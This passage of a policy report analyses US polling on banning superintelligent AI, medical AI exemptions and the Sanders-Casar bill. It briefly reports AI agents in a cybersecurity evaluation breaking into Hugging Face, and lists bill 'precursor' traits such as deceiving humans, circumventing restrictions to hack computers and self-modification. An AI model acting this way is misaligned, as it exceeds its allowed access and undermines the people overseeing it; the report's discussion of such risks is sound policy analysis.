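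Opinions on medical AI differ most between people who use AI and people who don't. In the Annenberg survey, 72% of those who had used it many times in the past month expected it to help medical research, compared with 31% of those who had not used it at all. Heavy users were nearly as likely as non-users to want more regulation (60% compared with 67%). At least 32% of heavy users therefore held both opinions, compared with at most 31% of non-users.

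These patterns can't show whether the same people hold both views. Women could support a ban more than men do and be less hopeful about AI in medicine, yet most women who want a ban could also want AI to help read their scans.

### Measuring the overlap directly

Bryson Gillette has each respondent's answers on expert-level AI, so it could replace the range of 40% to 57% with a single number without running a new survey. Pew could likewise count how many respondents both rate AI's risks as high and want it to help develop medicines, a figure between 23% and 57%.

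The AIMS data are open to anyone, but the measures that Bullock and colleagues used don't include a medical question. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, with wording closer to an actual ban. In that poll, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 24% were not sure. But these are only overall percentages, and combining the 69% with Annenberg's 57% on medical research, from almost the same weeks, guarantees an overlap of only 26%.

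A new survey could ask the same people two questions, placed well apart and in random order. The first would be what the law should do about AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, with the options "never allow it", "allow it only once it is proven safe", "allow it under strict rules" and "allow it". The second would be whether companies and hospitals should continue, limit or stop developing AI for one named medical use. Cross-tabulating the answers would show how many people want both a ban on superhuman AI and continued development of AI for that medical use.

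A single question offering "ban superhuman AI but keep medical AI" would be cheaper than two questions, but that option would attract people with no settled opinion because it sounds like a sensible compromise. When the questions are asked separately, respondents cannot see that the two answers form a single position.

Respondents who gave both answers should then get a third question: "If a system covered by the ban might help to cure diseases, should the law make an exception for it?" People who say no support the ban even after considering that benefit, while those who say yes want an exemption that covers much more than narrow medical tools. If at least 53% of a random sample of 2,000 people gave both answers, that would be enough to show that a majority of the public holds both views.

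## Where voters draw the line between a medical tool and a banned system

Premise 4 is that voters would ban and permit roughly the same AI systems as a law would. They probably would for a narrow medical tool, such as software that reads scans. But the best-known US bill seems to go further on general-purpose models that can do a doctor's work than most voters are likely to realize, and pollsters have not asked about such cases.

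### The systems that respondents wanted to hold back

In the Future of Life Institute survey, Bryson Gillette described each kind of AI to respondents before asking about it. Expert-level AI was defined as autonomous, and respondents read seven examples of what it could do. Two were diagnosing and treating medical conditions as well as specialist doctors do, and carrying out original scientific research from start to finish without human guidance. The other five were managing corporate strategy, writing software for critical infrastructure, drafting contracts, teaching university courses and learning entirely new skills.

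None of the six examples of superhuman AI involved treating patients. Two could still lead to new treatments: making scientific discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, and inventing technologies in biology and other sciences. Respondents also read that such systems could outmaneuver human organizations and design even better AI.

The 57% who would hold back expert-level AI had just read that it could do a specialist doctor's job. They may not have objected to its medical abilities, though, because respondents had to accept or refuse all seven abilities together. Someone alarmed by AI that writes the software for power plants would have given the same answer as someone alarmed by AI that treats patients.

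The description also tied medicine to autonomy. Most Americans accept AI in diagnosis only if a doctor stays involved, so many of the 57% may have been rejecting the autonomy rather than the diagnosis. Control matters to voters outside medicine too. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. If people mainly care about human control, they draw the line by who makes the decisions, while the proposed laws draw it by what a system can do. A supervising doctor might make a general-purpose model acceptable to many patients, but wouldn't change whether those laws allow a company to build it.

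### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the full text of 23 September sets a higher bar, requiring the system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

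Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes a post on X in which the senator defined superintelligence more simply, as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can operate independently and beyond human control.

| Definition | How capable the system must be | Over how much |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI, Bryson Gillette | As good as skilled human experts, and autonomous | A wide range of tasks |
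| Superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette | Significantly better than the best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders's post, quoted by Axios | Smarter than any human, and beyond human control | Not stated |
| Summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar | Matches or exceeds human performance | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Text of the bill, as described by Stan | Exceeds human performance | Most domains or tasks |

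The summary's definition is very close to the survey's expert-level AI, except that it doesn't require autonomy. It might have applied almost immediately. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors published the definition, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The word "match" apparently no longer appears in the text, so a system that only equals human specialists should fall outside the main definition.

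It is less clear whether "human" performance means that of the average adult or that of an expert. The average adult cannot read a medical scan, so a general-purpose model could beat the average adult in most domains while falling short of the experts in all of them.

On either reading, the bill sets a lower threshold than the survey does for superhuman AI. That alone doesn't necessarily put the bill at odds with the public, since roughly half of adults would hold back both expert-level and superhuman AI. The bigger mismatch is that the bill's ban is permanent, while only 30% of adults wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI.

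A system can also fall under the ban without meeting the main definition. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text in a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name five:

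- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Voters are unlikely to have this list in mind when they approve of banning superintelligence. Deceiving humans is on the list, and Bryson Gillette counts it among the things that AI can already do, but just over half of the adults in its survey did not know this.

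The bill's second tier, below the ban, would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department, and approval before releasing one to the public. Companies could presumably go on developing smaller systems that have none of the precursor traits.

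Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes a lot of hardware. Scher and colleagues give the 2025 price of 16 H100s, chips widely used to train AI, as about $500,000. If each chip performs about half a quadrillion operations a second, the 16 together would need around 40 years to reach the threshold. A hospital or university laboratory training a tool for one purpose will stay far below it.

The sponsors' summary, Roll Call's report and the Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), do not mention an exemption for medicine, though all three could have left out a short clause. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and was enthusiastic about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". That would have been the natural time to mention an exemption if the bill had one. The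 sponsors seem to be relying on the scope of the ban to protect medical AI.

The word "superintelligence" may also soon change meaning. Trump told the United Nations in September that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", as Cappelletti reports. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on 29 September to replace the old term. If the new name catches on, some voters will hear "ban superintelligence" as a proposal to ban all AI, including tools that read medical scans. Pollsters can avoid this by defining the word in the question.

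### Whether a ban would cost medical breakthroughs

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objected on the day of the announcement. ITIF president Daniel Castro argued in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. He wrote that a sweeping ban would give up much of this, largely because of predictions about what AI might become. He would prefer safety research and testing to proceed alongside development.

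The statement came out nearly three weeks before the bill's text, and it overstates the bill by calling it a ban on advances in AI, since companies could still improve many systems. But its main point holds for large general-purpose models. If the next important treatments come from those models, the pause would delay them, and the permanent ban could rule some out. The delay might be long, because Congress would have to create a department, and the department would have to hire staff and write rules, before the pause could end.

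Supporters of a ban reply that medicine doesn't need superintelligence. Hardin quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, as saying that humanity can get the most out of AI without superintelligence. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if the danger comes from systems like large language models and the medical benefits come from quite different systems, then caution about language models doesn't delay those benefits. The commenter noted one exception, that a language model might itself automate medical research.

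If narrow tools produce most of the cures, Castro's objection is weak and a ban would deprive patients of little. If general-purpose models come to run research projects on their own, as in the survey's description of expert-level AI, a ban would forgo some cures, and its supporters would have to argue that the added safety justifies losing them. Voters probably have at least vague views about which kind of AI will produce cures. Someone who expects them to come from specialized medical software would see no sacrifice in supporting a ban.

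Other critics of the bill would keep the idea but change the wording. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls a permanent, unilateral ban on superhuman AI research too broad, though he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years. He instead recommends language by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under Aguirre's version, developers could continue to build both narrowly scoped tools and systems that are well below the current frontier in software development, cyber capabilities and autonomy. They could build systems that combine more intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating to an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control them.

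Aguirre's version fits the survey answers better than the bill does. It is a conditional ban, which most of the 57% who would hold back expert-level AI could presumably support. It also explicitly protects narrow tools, so medical developers would not have to infer from a definition that their products are legal.

### Three medical systems

The difference between a voter's line and a legal one is easiest to see in specific systems, so the table applies the survey's descriptions and the bill, as reported, to three.

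| System | Survey's descriptions | Bill's main definition | Precursor traits | Pause at 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader trained only on images | Fits neither | Outside | None | Outside |
| Protein-structure model used in drug design | Fits neither | Outside | Possibly weapons design | Probably outside |
| General-purpose model that diagnoses patients and writes code | Close to expert-level AI | Depends on how good it is | Probably at least one | Inside if large enough |

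The scan reader is easy to classify as a medical tool. It may be more accurate than any radiologist, but it does one kind of work, pursues no goals and can't learn a new job. Finding a hundred different diseases is far from most of what humans do with their minds, even if a lawyer could argue that it counts as a broad range of "tasks". Among voters, 81% prefer that AI and a human read their scans together. Nothing in the polls suggests that people who want to ban superhuman AI have scan readers in mind.

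Even so, this case depends on how the company built the tool. A second company could sell a scan reader that is really a large general-purpose model with a medical interface. Patients would see the same product and get the same results, but the second tool could be illegal because of other things the underlying model can do. Pollsters ask about reading scans, not about the model behind the tool, so the 81% presumably includes people who would be surprised if one of the two tools were banned.

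A protein-structure model is harder to classify. By the survey's definitions, it is neither expert-level nor superhuman, because it isn't autonomous and can only predict the shapes of proteins. But people often remember examples better than definitions. A respondent who had just read about "scientific discoveries far beyond what human researchers could achieve" might well consider the model superhuman AI because it does something no biologist can do by hand.

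The bill's main definition also excludes this model. But the model could still be banned for helping to design weapons, because a model that helps chemists find a drug could also help someone design a toxin. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a sponsor of the bill, cited AI's recent use in creating new viruses as evidence that it could help people develop bioweapons. Whether the ban would cover a particular protein model depends on how much help a regulator would count as "uplift". If any help counts, the ban could reach a good deal of drug-design software, but most of it would probably be allowed if the help has to get a would-be attacker past a serious obstacle.

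The uncertainty alone could deter researchers, because the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, as Reason notes, and reach 20 years in prison in some cases. A laboratory that released a model knowing it might help with toxins would have reason to seek legal advice.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would treat the same model differently, because it sets limits mainly by computation. A training run of up to 10²² operations, about two weeks' work for the 16 chips, would need no permission. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would need one of the treaty's exemptions for medicine.

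Polls offer only limited evidence of what voters think about protein models. Most Americans want AI to have some role in developing medicines, but in 2022 few had heard of protein-structure AI. Mandatory standards, a popular option in the AI Policy Institute's polling, included guardrails against bioweapons, so voters seem to want that danger addressed. No pollster appears to have asked about a single system that could help with both drugs and weapons, so we can only guess whether people would want to license it, restrict who can use it or forbid it.

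Voters and the bill are most likely to differ over general-purpose models. Such a model can diagnose patients and write software, two of the seven abilities in the survey's description of expert-level AI. If it also works autonomously, it fits that description well. Its medical skill hardly matters under the bill, but its coding does, because a model that writes code well can help build the next one. Reason describes how far this has already gone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

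Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating AI research, but the bill also covers systems that "automate" it. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. By their description, the ban would cover the leading companies' existing systems.

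A model might avoid the ban in two ways. A regulator could decide that a model "automates" AI research only if it does the whole job without people, though that reading is hard to reconcile with what the sponsors said about current models. A company might also be able to keep a model legal by removing its dangerous capabilities, a process the new agency would supervise according to the Sanders and Casar summary. This could work for medicine if developers can remove a model's skill at hacking or AI research without making it worse at diagnosis.

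If Schlangen is right, a hospital that kept a copy of such a model on its own computers could be breaking the law, because the ban covers possession. Scher and colleagues would let the hospital keep using it. Aguirre's wording would allow a new medical model that was well below the frontier in coding, hacking and autonomy, however good it was at medicine.

The polls on this case conflict. Most adults would hold back expert-level AI, and only 30% are comfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, which suggests that few would miss the model. But 34% of adults already use chatbots for health, mostly general-purpose models of this kind. The 68% who backed the bill in the Data for Progress poll were asked about superintelligence and a temporary pause. Most of them could easily oppose taking away a chatbot that people use today, but no pollster seems to have asked about that.

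A smaller bill would avoid much of this conflict. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds, should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. Such a law would not restrict scan readers or protein models, and would restrict the general-purpose model only for its ability to do AI research. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64% called systems improving beyond human intervention a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and many researchers might hope to use self-improving AI to solve those challenges.

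### The trade-off that pollsters have not put to voters

No poll published by early December 2026 appears to have asked Americans directly whether they would accept a longer wait for cures in return for a ban. Nor does any appear to have asked whether a ban should exempt medical research, or whether the law should treat narrow and general AI differently. The gap is perhaps unsurprising, since Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes its 2025 survey as, to the Institute's knowledge, the first large public one to deal specifically with such advanced AI. It encourages independent researchers to run more.

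That survey comes closest to a trade-off question. At least 40% of adults called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI and still wanted it held back. Many of them may have expected it soon, since 49% of all respondents expected expert-level AI within two years. So a good many people seem willing to wait for something they think is both useful and near. But the survey didn't specify how long the wait would be or how many patients it would affect, and the same people might answer differently if it did.

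A pollster could measure the trade-off by telling each respondent that a ban on superhuman AI might delay new treatments for serious diseases by a randomly chosen number of years (zero, two, ten or thirty). If support held up at ten years, campaigners could stop worrying about the argument that a ban would delay medical breakthroughs. If support collapsed at two, they would need a medical exemption or a convincing case that narrow AI tools can develop those treatments.

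A second experiment could find the line itself. Respondents would read about a medical AI system and say whether the law should let companies build it. The description would vary at random in three ways:

- The system does one medical job, or it does that job and hundreds of others.
- A doctor approves each decision, or the system acts alone.
- Experts say that it could help someone to design a weapon, or the description doesn't mention weapons.

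That makes eight versions, each read by only about 250 of the 2,000 respondents. Comparing the two settings of any single feature would still use the whole sample, 1,000 against 1,000, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If support fell sharply when the system went from one job to hundreds, voters would be drawing the line roughly where Aguirre does. If only the doctor's approval mattered, most people would be content with a general-purpose model under supervision, and a law banning it for what it can do would not match their view.

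## How firm these opinions are

Premise 5 is that voters keep their views when they hear about alternatives, costs and counterarguments. When a pollster offered strict safety rules as an alternative, support for a broad ban fell by two-thirds. Apart from that, the majority for holding back superhuman AI looks fairly firm. Support would have to drop 14 points to erase the 64% majority in the Future of Life Institute survey, and differences in recruitment and question wording probably account for 10 points at most. An organized campaign against a ban could lower support by more, but nobody appears to have tested the effect of one.

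### Volunteers and random samples

Most of the polls on a ban relied at least partly on opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. The best way to check whether this affects the results would be to ask volunteers and a random sample the same question about a ban in the same week. No pollster seems to have done that, but several asked in 2026 whether AI is developing too fast.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll that Labow presented used randomly recruited panels. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports two polls of volunteers, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Fox News poll.

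| Fieldwork, 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| 17–23 February | Pew | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | not given | 2% | not given |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | about 65%, judging by its results for each party | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

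YouGov polls volunteers, and its 71% is 7 or 8 points higher than the results from random samples. That gap is hardly larger than the difference of about 6 points between YouGov's own two polls, which were three weeks apart and had similar wording.

Whether people can say "not sure" seems to matter more. Pew recruits at random and YouGov does not, yet among those who gave an opinion, 75% in Pew's poll and about 74% in YouGov's later one said "too fast". In the AP-NORC and Fox News polls, where nearly everyone chose one of the three answers, the figures were 65% and 60%. Many people who would otherwise have said they were unsure probably chose "about right".

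These results show no sign that online volunteers like AI more than other people do. YouGov's volunteers were, if anything, slightly more worried. How the pollsters recruited people could plausibly have shifted the results on a ban by up to about 6 points in either direction.

Some members of opt-in panels also click through surveys for the reward without reading them. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey that used three such panels, tried to catch them by asking respondents what they had done in the past week. The options included watching television, winning an Olympic gold medal and getting a license to operate a submarine. People who slip past such checks and say yes to everything can badly distort estimates of rare opinions, but they have little effect on majorities. If 5% of a sample said yes to everything,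 true support of 60% would appear as 62%.

### The tendency to agree

The 2023 AIMS survey is the most prone to acquiescence bias because it asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I support a global ban on…". Its majorities of over 70% for bans on robot-human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans suggest that many people were agreeing with the general idea of caution. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) averaged three of the ban questions into a single measure called "AI Caution".

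The Sentience Institute also asked its question on slowing AI in reverse, and support and opposition added up to 108%. If some respondents agree with either version and everyone else answers consistently, the excess means that 8% agree regardless of content. Removing those 8% from the 63% who supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI leaves 55 out of the remaining 92, or 60%, so on this estimate acquiescence added only about 3 points. Even if none of those 8% really supported the ban, support would still be 55%.

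Pauketat and colleagues calculated the AIMS percentages only among respondents who had an opinion, so the 63% is not a share of all adults. *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* (Dullaghan, 2022) reports that 10% to 12% of people answered "don't know" to proposed bans in the Sentience Institute's surveys on animal farming, which used the same kind of statement. If 10% also had no opinion on the AI ban, the corrected 60% would be 54% of all adults, and the most pessimistic estimate would be just under half.

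But acquiescence can't explain the wider pattern, because people reject proposals that would loosen control of AI. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a centrist think tank, and the polling firm GBAO. 37% supported getting rid of state laws that slow AI down, while 84% supported safety standards for the most powerful models. (The memo also gives the 37% as 15%, presumably the share who strongly supported the idea.) The Future of Life Institute got its 64% by asking people to choose from a list of options, not to agree with a statement.

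Pauketat and colleagues noted that respondents felt some excitement and awe about AI as well as fear, and concluded that people were "supporting slower development without stopping development altogether". This conclusion fits the autumn 2026 polls, in which more people wanted to slow AI than to stop it.

### Sponsors and what they tell respondents

An advocacy group can influence a poll by choosing the question, describing dangers before asking it, or publishing only the results it likes. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for a progressive campaign group, is an example of describing dangers first. It asks whether people could use AI to develop nuclear or biological weapons, or AI could blackmail its users, and 63% of all adults said yes. The next question listed is whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe. If respondents saw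 the questions in that order, they had just been thinking about weapons and blackmail when they considered a safety rule.

The preamble in the Future of Life Institute survey was longer and more balanced, describing both benefits and risks, but it also contained a claim that favors a ban. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers believe expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks.

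Respondents don't seem to have simply accepted the survey's preamble. Only about a third thought it very likely that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many researchers expect it. Respondents who discounted the sponsor's most alarming claim probably didn't take their whole opinion from the preamble.

Elsey and Moss provide the best estimate of the effect of a more neutral introduction. Their version of a question about a pause got 7 to 10 points less support than YouGov's versions. Differences between the samples may explain part of that gap, so wording of this kind could probably explain at most 10 points.

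Sponsors that aren't campaigning for a ban have found similar majorities. Third Way, which advises policymakers to combine guardrails with continued innovation, concluded that voters want them to "manage AI, not stop it". Yet 65% of the voters in its survey supported pausing data center construction until there are rules for AI. Whittaker describes this as one of the extremes that voters reject, because it was among the three least popular policies tested. A campaigner for a pause could have presented the same 65% as a victory. In this case the sponsor's view affected the interpretation much more than the percentage.

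Selective publication is harder to check, since outsiders can't see what an organization left out. But the AI Policy Institute published a result showing that only 21% preferred a ban to safety standards, and the Future of Life Institute reported that 83% saw cures as a good reason to build expert-level AI. Groups that hid every unfavorable result would probably have withheld both. The AI Policy Institute's result is weaker evidence of openness, however, because the institute campaigns for regulation, which was the more popular option.

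### People who know more about AI

If support for holding back superhuman AI came mostly from ignorance, it should be lowest among people who know most about the technology. The Future of Life Institute survey found the opposite. Bryson Gillette asked people what AI can already do and scored their answers out of 16:

| View on superhuman AI | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
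| Never build it, or not until it is proven safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Ambiguous | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Go ahead | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Human extinction is a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Solving all major scientific challenges is a good reason to build it | 69% | 67% | 59% |

The 23-point gap between the highest and lowest scorers has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance can't explain it. High and low scorers differ much more in how seriously they take the risks than in how much they value the benefits. Among high scorers, 67% said advanced AI is very likely to harm humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards, compared with 30% of low scorers.

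Low scorers gave answers close to 50% on almost every risk. Some may have been uncertain and others clicking at random. Leaving them all out would raise support for a ban from 64% to about 66%, so uninformed and careless respondents were probably not inflating it.

The result changes when people rate their own knowledge. Of the people who rated their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of those who scored low on the test. Bryson Gillette concludes that people who claim the most experience tend to think like low scorers, supporting regulation but trusting technology companies more.

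These findings are compatible because test scores and self-assessment are only loosely related. Of the people who scored high, 45% said they had a basic understanding of AI and 35% a working knowledge, so at most 20% could have called themselves advanced or expert. People who chose those labels tended to be young men. Many worked in technology, so some had a financial interest in AI as well as knowledge of it. They may also know things that a quiz on current capabilities doesn't measure, such as how researchers try to make models safe.

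The quiz isn't a neutral test of expertise either, since a high score partly reflects awareness of AI's dangers. Still, the results count against the claim that people would drop their support for a ban if they understood AI.

People who use AI more tend to like it more. In Third Way's survey, 55% of daily users viewed AI favorably, compared with 31% of all voters. Most daily users (57%) expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 74% of non-users expected a negative one. If using AI makes people like it, support for a ban could gradually fall as more people use it. But only 3% of daily users said that AI needs no regulation, compared with 6% of non-users, so people may come to like AI and still want strict limits on it.

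### Hearing both sides

Ordinary polls record what people say before anybody has argued with them. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland instead runs what it calls policymaking simulations. In its 2025 survey on AI, 1,202 adults went through these steps online:

1. They read a briefing on what AI can do and what worries people about it.
2. They read a specific proposal, such as requiring AI programs to pass safety tests before general use.
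3. They read arguments for and against it in turn, and rated how convincing each one was. For the testing proposal, there were five on each side.
4. They read the proposal again, rated it from 0 to 10, and said whether they favored or opposed it.

Experts from both sides reviewed the text to make sure that it was accurate and contained the strongest arguments. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the results with those of a similar survey in March 2024:

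| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs that make important decisions before general use | 81% | 79% |
| Audit such programs once they are in use | 77% | 78% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained them, if the government asks | 72% | 74% |
| Label deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images and recordings | 83% | 80% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% |
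| Seek a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 81% | 74% |

Many people in these majorities also found arguments on the other side convincing. On safety tests, 60% found it convincing that excessive caution would hurt innovation and could deprive people of many of AI's benefits. As 83% found the first argument for testing convincing, at least 43% were convinced by both. Only 20% opposed the proposal, so most of those convinced by both must have gone on to favor it.

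Before answering any questions about regulation, respondents also read in the briefing that AI could help create life-saving drugs and detect tumors earlier than doctors can. 79% still supported mandatory testing, including of AI used in health care. But this support was somewhat lukewarm, since only 70% rated the proposal above 5 on the scale, where 5 meant "just tolerable". At least 9 points of the 79% therefore came from people who rated it just tolerable or worse.

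The weapons treaty is the closest of these proposals to a ban on superhuman AI. It would outlaw one dangerous use worldwide, let armies keep AI that finds targets for a human to approve, and give a United Nations agency the right to inspect. Respondents read the usual objection, that countries and terrorist groups outside the treaty would gain an advantage. Although 60% found it convincing, nearly three-quarters still supported the treaty. The 7-point fall since 2024 is too large to be sampling error alone, but the two surveys can't show what caused it.

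These simulations are limited as evidence about a ban. The Program for Public Consultation asked for people's views on each proposal only after they had seen the arguments, and it had no comparison group that skipped them, so its results measure the support that remained but not how much the arguments changed it. The briefing mentioned the fear that highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable, but the program did not ask about forbidding companies to build it. People could easily keep supporting testing after hearing arguments but stop supporting a ban.

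### How a campaign could reduce support

Polling on slaughterhouse bans offers a worrying precedent for campaigners. Surveys by the Sentience Institute and others had found that about 39% to 43% of Americans supported a ban, though only about 1% are vegetarian. Dullaghan, writing for Rethink Priorities, describes surveys in 2022 that tested whether this support was real by presenting the ban as a proposal by members of Congress, with a short argument on each side.

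In the first survey, of 700 people, support was 20% among those who only answered and 8% among those also asked to explain their answer. A second survey of 2,698 people, all asked to explain, found 16% in favor and 68% opposed. So support fell by roughly half once people saw a concrete proposal with arguments, and by more when they had to give reasons. The drop is too large to dismiss, although the first survey's estimates are imprecise (the 20% could be anything from 11% to 35%) and the people came from a different pool than in the earlier polls.

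Some people had misunderstood the original question. Dullaghan cites an earlier study in which 27% of those who agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses said afterwards that they hadn't realized slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat. "Superintelligence" is a much less familiar word, and the AIMS supplement deliberately left it undefined.

Support for an AI ban should be firmer than support for a slaughterhouse ban, because a slaughterhouse ban would take away food that most people eat, and nobody yet uses superhuman AI. Unlike support for a slaughterhouse ban, support for an AI ban also stayed about the same when the question format changed. About 63% supported a ban in the agree/disagree format, and 64% chose "never" or "not until it is proven safe" from a list after reading about benefits and risks. The two cases would be much more alike if opponents persuaded people that an AI ban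 would take away a medicine or a chatbot they rely on.

Two counterarguments seem likely to dominate such a campaign. One is that China would get ahead, which voters don't currently give much weight. Competition with China ranked last among the concerns Third Way tested, and Balara reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, just 5% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on US competition with China, while 43% expected a negative one and 30% were unsure. A campaign could still change this, particularly among Republicans, who care more about the subject.

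More people already accept the premise of the argument about lost cures. Third Way found that 81% of voters think AI is likely to speed up research and unlock medical breakthroughs. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 60% for competing with other countries. A medical exemption would therefore protect a ban from what is probably its opponents' best argument. No published experiment appears to have measured how far either argument would reduce support for a ban, or whether an exemption would restore that support.

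Ballot measure campaigns are a rough guide to how firm these opinions are. Experienced campaigners usually expect an early lead to shrink, because opponents only have to raise doubts and people who are unsure tend to vote against change. Dullaghan mentions a proposed ban on new slaughterhouses within Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which lost by 48% to 52% in November 2022. Support was far higher than the 16% in the national survey, but the organizers wanted to keep a plant out of the neighborhood and didn't object to slaughterhouses elsewhere. In a Swiss vote on factory farming, mentioned in a comment on the same work, 37% supported a ban. Support for a ban therefore doesn't necessarily collapse in a real vote, though both of these bans failed.

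### Changes over time

Opinions that barely change between surveys are more likely to be real. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February–March and June–July 2026. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 40%. Both changes are within the margin of error.

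Totals can stay stable while many people change their minds in opposite directions, so Annenberg also calculated the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI. People's opinions on AI's impact were thus about as consistent as their reports of their own behavior, which is fairly good for a subject that many have only recently begun to think about. Still, with a correlation of 0.64, many people could have moved at least one step on the scale.

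Opinion on data centers changed much faster. Over the same four months, opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Attitudes to AI can evidently change quickly once the subject becomes concrete. This change was towards more restriction, but it suggests that opinion on a ban could also shift once a real law is in the news.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack was close to what advocates of a ban had warned about, so one might have expected it to raise support for a ban.

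The polls show no clear jump in worry. The Quinnipiac University Poll is the best source because it used the same question before and after. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points. In late September, the share was 53%. Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September are also similar, though they come from different pollsters. Annenberg's fieldwork ended on 19 July, too early to measure the public's response.

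None of these questions was well suited to detecting an effect. An attack on a platform for software developers has little to do with most people's daily lives, and someone who already thought AI was moving too fast could not give a stronger answer. Quinnipiac asked in September about the threat to human survival, and 38% were very concerned, but there is no earlier published result to compare this with.

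Worry about AI has grown over the longer term, with some reversals. Gallup found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Fox News figures show confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly falling from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. RealClearPolling bases its claim that Americans "increasingly believe" the government can't do so on these figures, but a drop this small could easily be chance.

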